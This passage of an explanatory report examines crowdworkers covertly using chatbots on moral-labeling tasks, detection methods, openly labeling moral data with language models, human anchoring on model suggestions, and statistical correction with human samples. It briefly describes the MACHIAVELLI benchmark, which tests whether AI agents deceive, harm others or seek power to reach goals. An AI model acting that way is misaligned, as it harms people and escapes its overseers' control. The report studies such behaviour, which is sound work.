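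When workers choose from fixed options, there is no text to classify and no typing to record. A team can add an open-ended question to get some evidence about the worker. When Xu and Malkin asked for the shape of a red ball, 80% of flagged participants described it as a sphere or spherical, while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle". But such a question can only raise suspicion about the worker, because she may have used a chatbot for that answer and judged every moral item herself, or answered it herself and used a chatbot for the moral items.

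### Peer prediction adjusted for model answers

Zhang, Pang and colleagues developed a detection method that needs only the labels. Ordinary peer prediction rewards annotators for matching each other on the same item and penalizes them for matching on different items, so it can favor annotators who copy from a shared source. The researchers therefore ask a language model for its answers and compare annotators only on items to which the model gave the same answer.

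Suppose the source in the earlier example is a language model that gives the shared verdict on 80% of items, while careful annotators give it on 90%. Ordinary peer prediction gave a pair of copiers a score of 0.5 and a pair of careful annotators 0.32.

When the score is computed only on items that the model calls wrong, copiers score zero. They answer "wrong" to every item, so their answers match 100% of the time on both the same item and different items. Careful annotators call 74% of these items wrong, because the model is mistaken about some of them. Their answers match 82% of the time on the same item and 62% of the time on different items, which gives a score of 0.20. The items that the model calls not wrong produce the same scores. The method therefore rewards annotators for information they share with other people but not with the model.

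This method works best if the team uses the same model as the copiers. Suppose the copiers use another model, which always gives the same answer to the same item and matches the team's model on 90% of items. Two copiers then score 0.18, almost as much as two careful annotators. In the researchers' tests, using a different model often left a substantial correlation between model answers and human labels. Even with two sets of answers from the same model, some correlation remained because the model's answers varied from one request to the next.

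To test the method, the researchers replaced some of the workers in their two datasets with simulated cheaters. Some copied GPT-4 on every item, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that a random original worker scored higher than a random cheater, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

| Labels | Simple agreement | Dawid–Skene | Ordinary peer prediction | Adjusted for model answers |
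|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Better chatbot reply | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The adjustment helped greatly with the chatbot replies and only slightly with the comments. It helped most in the crowds that were hardest to sort. On the chatbot replies, ordinary peer prediction scored 0.43 or lower in the worst tenth of simulated crowds, which means cheaters outranked honest workers more often than not. The adjusted method scored 0.77 or lower in its worst tenth. Model answers for half the items were usually enough to beat the ordinary version, so a team can save money by not getting them for every item.

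The test favored the method in some ways, because the team used the same model as the cheaters and those cheaters copied every answer. Real workers often use a chatbot for only part of a task, which would leave a fainter pattern. But some of the original workers may also have been careless or used a model, and the test counts their low scores as errors.

If everyone agrees with the model, as on many clear-cut moral items, all annotators score zero and the method can't identify who copied. An annotator with unusual moral views may still score near zero, as in ordinary peer prediction.

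### Why assisted answers get through

In the chat histories, 99.6% of assisted submissions were approved. The rate was 99.7% for submissions with bounded responses and 99.5% for those with free-form ones, so having text to inspect made almost no difference to payment. Researchers may still have noticed the assistance, since they can pay for an answer and exclude it from their data, but approval ratings won't identify these workers.

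Prolific offers researchers a detector for model use, but it covers only open-ended questions, and about half of the assisted submissions included a bounded response. Sehgal and colleagues recommend extending such safeguards to bounded responses and combining quality signals for each worker across studies. Even the 21 workers who used ChatGPT most did so on only about one in 18 submissions, so their work in a single moral labeling project would often show nothing unusual. A platform can compare hundreds of submissions per worker, but it would still need a reliable signal from each submission.

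## Labeling moral data openly with language models

In *open AI-assisted labeling*, a dataset's makers label items with a language model and report that they did, so they can check its answers against people's before relying on them. When a crowdworker secretly pastes items into a chatbot, researchers don't know where the labels came from.

Researchers can let a language model label every item alone, or show its labels to a person who confirms or changes them. They can also have people label a random sample without seeing the model's labels, then use the differences to correct the model's totals.

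### Models that label alone

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early example, MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether AI agents behave unethically in pursuit of a goal. Its 134 choose-your-own-adventure games contain more than half a million scenes, too many for people to label cheaply, so GPT-4 labeled them for behavior such as deception, harm to others and the pursuit of power. The researchers compared its labels and crowdworkers' labels with a reference set, and reported that language models did better than the human annotators. This comparison measures agreement with the people who made the reference set, which is a reasonable test for a question like whether a character lied, but a weaker one for how bad the lie was.

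Condez and colleagues used an image classifier in place of a language model. They trained it on images that 2,716 people had rated, then used it to assign moral foundations to about 12,600 new images. They checked its labels against the majority answer of human annotators on 200 images. Cohen's kappa was 0.45 for care, 0.34 for loyalty, 0.23 for fairness, 0.22 for purity and 0.02 for authority.

The researchers conclude that the classifier captures genuine moral patterns. This is plausible for care, but on authority the classifier matched people hardly more often than chance predicts. The annotators also agreed poorly with each other about authority, which limits how well any classifier could have done but doesn't make the authority labels more usable.

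Studies have reached opposite conclusions about using language models to label moral foundations in text. Trager and colleagues tested the language models Llama 3 and Ministral on their Reddit corpus, giving them instructions with or without five labeled examples. For comparison, they trained BERT, a much smaller and older model, on the corpus, along with a version of Llama. The table gives the best F1 score for each approach in predicting the coders' majority label.

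| | Prompted language model | Llama trained on the corpus | BERT trained on the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Loyalty | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Authority | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Purity | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

Trager and colleagues conclude that language models still lag behind on this task and that researchers still need corpora labeled by people.

Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, came to a similar conclusion with stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4. They found that the models missed most instances of some foundations, and they blamed fundamental limitations in moral reasoning. A month later, the same two researchers published the opposite finding. According to Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, language models typically rank among the top 25% of human annotators. Both papers tested Claude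 Sonnet 4 on the Reddit corpus, with these results:

| Foundation | Share missed, *The Moral Gap* | Share missed, *Beyond Human Judgment* |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 32% | 5% |
| Fairness | 49% | 12% |
| Loyalty | 54% | 9% |
| Authority | 57% | 17% |
| Purity | 70% | 8% |

### Why the results conflict

The two papers differ mainly in the rule for deciding which foundations a comment expressed. *The Moral Gap* counted a foundation as present if at least one coder had marked it. Under this rule, a foundation that a single coder marked by mistake becomes part of the correct answer, and a model that leaves it out is scored as wrong.

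Suppose 2% of texts express purity and three coders each misjudge a random 5% of texts. At least one coder will mark purity in about 16% of texts, but only one in eight of those texts will express it. If one coder's mark is enough for a purity label, a model that made no mistakes would appear to miss seven-eighths of the labels. The same model would appear to miss 26% if a label required a majority of the coders.

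*Beyond Human Judgment* estimated the true labels with a version of the Dawid–Skene model, which gives less weight to coders who often seem to be wrong. This handles slips better, but it probably makes the language model's error rates look too low, because the researchers included the language model as an extra annotator and its own answers helped determine the estimated labels. The human coders had the same advantage, so this affects the language model's error rates more than its rank among them.

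That rank also depends on *balanced accuracy*, which averages how often an annotator marks a foundation when it is present and how often they leave it unmarked when it is absent. Across three corpora, the models missed 19% of the foundations that were present, while people missed 53%. But the models also marked 16% of the absent ones, compared with 10% for people. With these error rates, the models score higher on balanced accuracy even when a foundation is so rare that false alarms outnumber the real cases.

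On Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4 had a balanced accuracy of 91% for purity, while the average coder had 70%. If purity is present in 2% of comments, as the majority labels suggest, only about 17% of Claude's purity labels would be correct, compared with 20% of the average coder's. A researcher who used either to list comments about purity would get mostly comments that were wrongly labeled.

The researchers also asked an expert to check some posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the coders had, and the expert agreed with the model on most of them. One Reddit comment asked whether French president Emmanuel Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No coder had marked any foundation, but Claude marked care, fairness and authority. Its explanation for care was that the word "dictator" implied people in need of protection. A coder could reasonably object that the writer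 never mentions those people. The guidelines for the Twitter corpus warn against unfounded speculation about what an author intended, so careful coders may have chosen not to infer some of the "missed" content.

The Reddit results are good evidence about small models that a team can run cheaply, but not about the largest ones. The language models that Trager and colleagues tested have about eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models in *Beyond Human Judgment*, has 671 billion.

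Models trained on a corpus have another advantage, because they can learn the habits of the coders who also labeled the test data. In *The Moral Gap*, the trained model was DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. Its F1 score for care on Reddit was 0.71 after training on Reddit labels and 0.62 after training on Twitter labels, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 0.61. For loyalty, it fell from 0.54 to 0.39, slightly below Claude's 0.40. DeBERTa still scored higher than Claude on authority and purity, so familiarity with the coders doesn't fully explain its advantage. A team starting a new corpus has no labels to train on, so the lower scores are a better guide to what it can expect.

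The wording of the prompt can change how readily a model finds moral content, so evidence that a model "under-detects" morality partly reflects the prompt used. When Skórski and Landowska rewrote their instructions to make the models report more moral content, the share of authority labels that Claude Sonnet 4 missed fell from 57% to 45%. But the model also found moral content in 63% of the comments that no coder had considered moral, up from 37%.

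### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

A team that has several human labels per item can run a more direct test. For each annotator, it counts how often her labels match the other annotators' labels on the items she labeled, and how often the model's labels match theirs on the same items. If the model matches them at least as often as most annotators do, it could replace one annotator without lowering agreement.

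Studies often report how often a model matches the majority label. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 items from ETHICS and had three people label each one again. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88 to 89% of items, and the people agreed with each other on 88%. These figures are not directly comparable, because a majority is easier to match than an individual. If every item had three yes-or-no labels, the figures imply that the best model matched individual annotators between 83% and 90% of the time, so it could be slightly better than another human annotator or noticeably worse.

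Small teams of annotators make rankings imprecise too. The version of the Reddit corpus in *Beyond Human Judgment* had six coders, so each model was ranked in a group of seven, and moving up one place raised its percentile by 14 points. Claude ranked first for authority, care and purity. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked last, at the 14th percentile, on whether a comment had any moral content.

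Passing the test would justify replacing one annotator, but not all of them. The three models that Machidon and colleagues tested agreed with each other on 91% of items, more often than people did. Five copies of a model, or five similar models, share many of their mistakes, so a majority vote among them removes much less error than a vote among five people.

### When people review a model's suggestions

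Having a person confirm each label can combine the model's speed with human judgment, but only to the extent that people overrule suggestions they disagree with.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowdworkers from Prolific. In the main task, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and marked which of 20 themes each one contained, such as mistrust of vaccines. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4, either listed under the excerpt as "suggested tags", listed as suggestions from AI, or already highlighted on the form. Five people labeled each excerpt in each version, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

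The human majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when workers saw no suggestions and 81 to 87% when they did. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift. The share of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five workers rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the form had already highlighted those labels.

The change was large enough to alter a researcher's conclusions about the conversations. Workers without suggestions found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, making this the rarest personal motivation. Workers who saw the listed suggestions found 19, making it one of the more common personal motivations.

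The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers felt more confident with the suggestions. About 12% failed the comprehension checks, with no significant difference between the versions, so the suggestions don't seem to have made people stop reading.

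The workers may sometimes have been right to change their answers, since a suggestion can help a tired reader notice a theme they overlooked. The experiment can't distinguish this from *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, because it had no independent standard for the correct themes. But the assisted labels are unsuitable for testing the model that made the suggestions. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted majority and 0.79 against the assisted one, though its own labels were the same in both comparisons.

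In an earlier study, *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) report that annotators at first questioned a model's suggested labels but grew more comfortable with them over time. Only two annotators received suggestions, so this evidence is little more than anecdotal.

Neither experiment asked for moral verdicts. People may be less willing to change their view of mercy killing than their reading of a conversation about vaccines. They have less reason to resist a model's suggestions when they code moral foundations, because the categories are unfamiliar and several labels often seem defensible. A team can measure how much the suggestions influence its own annotators by hiding the model's label on a random tenth of items. If annotators agree with the model on 60% of items when its label is hidden and 85% when it is shown, the suggestions are changing about a quarter of the answers.

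### Correcting a model with a human sample

Many research questions are about a whole set of items rather than single ones, such as what share of a set of actions people consider wrong. For these, a team can label most items with a model and still report an estimate based on human judgment. Statisticians call the general approach *prediction-powered inference*.

Suppose a model marks 40% of 10,000 actions as wrong. The team draws 500 of them at random and has people label them without seeing the model's answers. On those 500, people mark 5 percentage points fewer as wrong than the model does. The corrected estimate is

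40% − 5 points = 35%

Its uncertainty depends on how often people and the model disagree in either direction. Suppose the model alone marked 50 of the 500 actions as wrong, and people alone marked another 25. They disagreed on 15% of the sample, with a net difference of 5%, so

standard error = √((0.15 − 0.05²) / 500) = 0.017

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 31.6% to 38.4%. If the team had skipped the human sample and treated the model's labels as ordinary data, it would have reported 40%, plus or minus one point. That interval would have excluded the better estimate.

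The model's 10,000 labels saved the team only about 270 human labels. With the 500 human labels alone, the margin of error would have been 4.2 points instead of 3.4, and reaching 3.4 would have taken about 770 human labels without the model. If people and the model had disagreed on more than 23% of the sample, this simple correction would have been less precise than using the human labels alone.

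The method also can't repair individual labels. The team knows that the share of actions marked wrong is about 5 percentage points too high, but not which labels are mistaken. If the whole gap came from actions involving religion, which make up a tenth of the dataset, the model's rate would be 50 points too high for those actions and correct for the rest. Subtracting 5 points everywhere would then give wrong rates for both groups. A separate correction for the religious items would be based on about 50 human labels, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

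All of this requires a trustworthy human sample. The 500 items have to be drawn at random, because people and the model may disagree more on items chosen for their difficulty. The annotators also have to judge each item themselves. If they copied a fifth of their labels from the same model, the gap would shrink from 5 points to 4 and the estimate would be 36%. If they answered a tenth of the items by coin toss, it would be 36.5%. Showing them the model's suggestions could be worse, because their answers would move toward the model's and the disagreements would disappear. The estimate would then stay near 40%, with a misleadingly narrow interval.

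The team also has to decide whether the human labels should represent individual judgments or the majority view. If 40% of people would call each action wrong, individual answers would average 40% "wrong", while majority votes from large groups would mark none of the actions as wrong. Either can be the right target, but a correction toward one doesn't help estimate the other.

### Is a model's verdict evidence of what people think?

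One practical reason to use models openly is cost. In May 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $3 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input, according to *The Moral Gap*. If an item and its instructions take 250 tokens, sending 10,000 items costs $7.50, plus a charge for the short answers. Having five people label every item, at ten seconds per label, would take about 139 hours in total and cost $1,390 at $10 an hour. A team could spend the difference on having people carefully label a sample.

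Language models don't get tired after 9,000 comments, and a team can apply the same instructions to every item. If the team publishes the prompt and the exact model version, other researchers can repeat the labeling or try different wording. Dataset users who want only human judgments can leave out the model's labels, which they can't do when workers have secretly used a chatbot.

The main objection to labeling with models is that a moral dataset is supposed to record what people think, and a model's label is at best a prediction of that. The objection is weaker for coding tasks. Whether a comment appeals to loyalty depends on the comment and the definition, so a model's label can be right even when most coders are wrong. But if the label is supposed to mean that people consider an action wrong, people's answers are what is being measured, so a model's label can't correct them.

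Predictions can still be useful evidence if researchers have tested them on similar items. An 88% match with the majority is far better than guessing. However, Machidon and colleagues took their items from ETHICS, which has been public since 2020, so the items may have been in the models' training data. The five annotators also had a broadly Central European background. The result doesn't show how well the same models would predict other people's verdicts on new scenarios.

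In some of the mismatches, the human annotators all agreed with each other. In one item, a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer who bought a nice truck. All three annotators found the expectation reasonable, and all three leading models rejected it. A dataset labeled only by those models would record it as unreasonable, and checking the models against each other wouldn't reveal a problem.

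Models and people can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In one item, someone is asked whether they should pay cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all the items about duties, people chose "irrelevant" most often (38% of their answers), and the leading models chose "morally wrong" most often (57%). A model that rejects this excuse because of the theft could wrongly reject a shocking but valid excuse in a new item.

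The evidence on reasons is weaker than the evidence on verdicts. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. When people and models chose moral principles to explain why everyday actions were wrong, two people's choices overlapped by 42% on average, compared with 35% for a person and a model. The leading models overlapped with each other by 69%, so their reasons were somewhat different from people's and more uniform.

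More capable models may not be closer to the public in their moral judgments. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared models from most major providers with a nationally representative human sample. The models relied on different moral foundations from the public and from one another, and these differences grew as the models became more capable. A team that validated an older model would therefore need to validate its successor against a new human sample before switching.

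In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually justify using a model as a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ones, which proves little if the human scores are poor. They cite work in which such correlations looked artificially high when the human annotators were uncertain, and other work in which models applied a criterion differently from how the prompt defined it.
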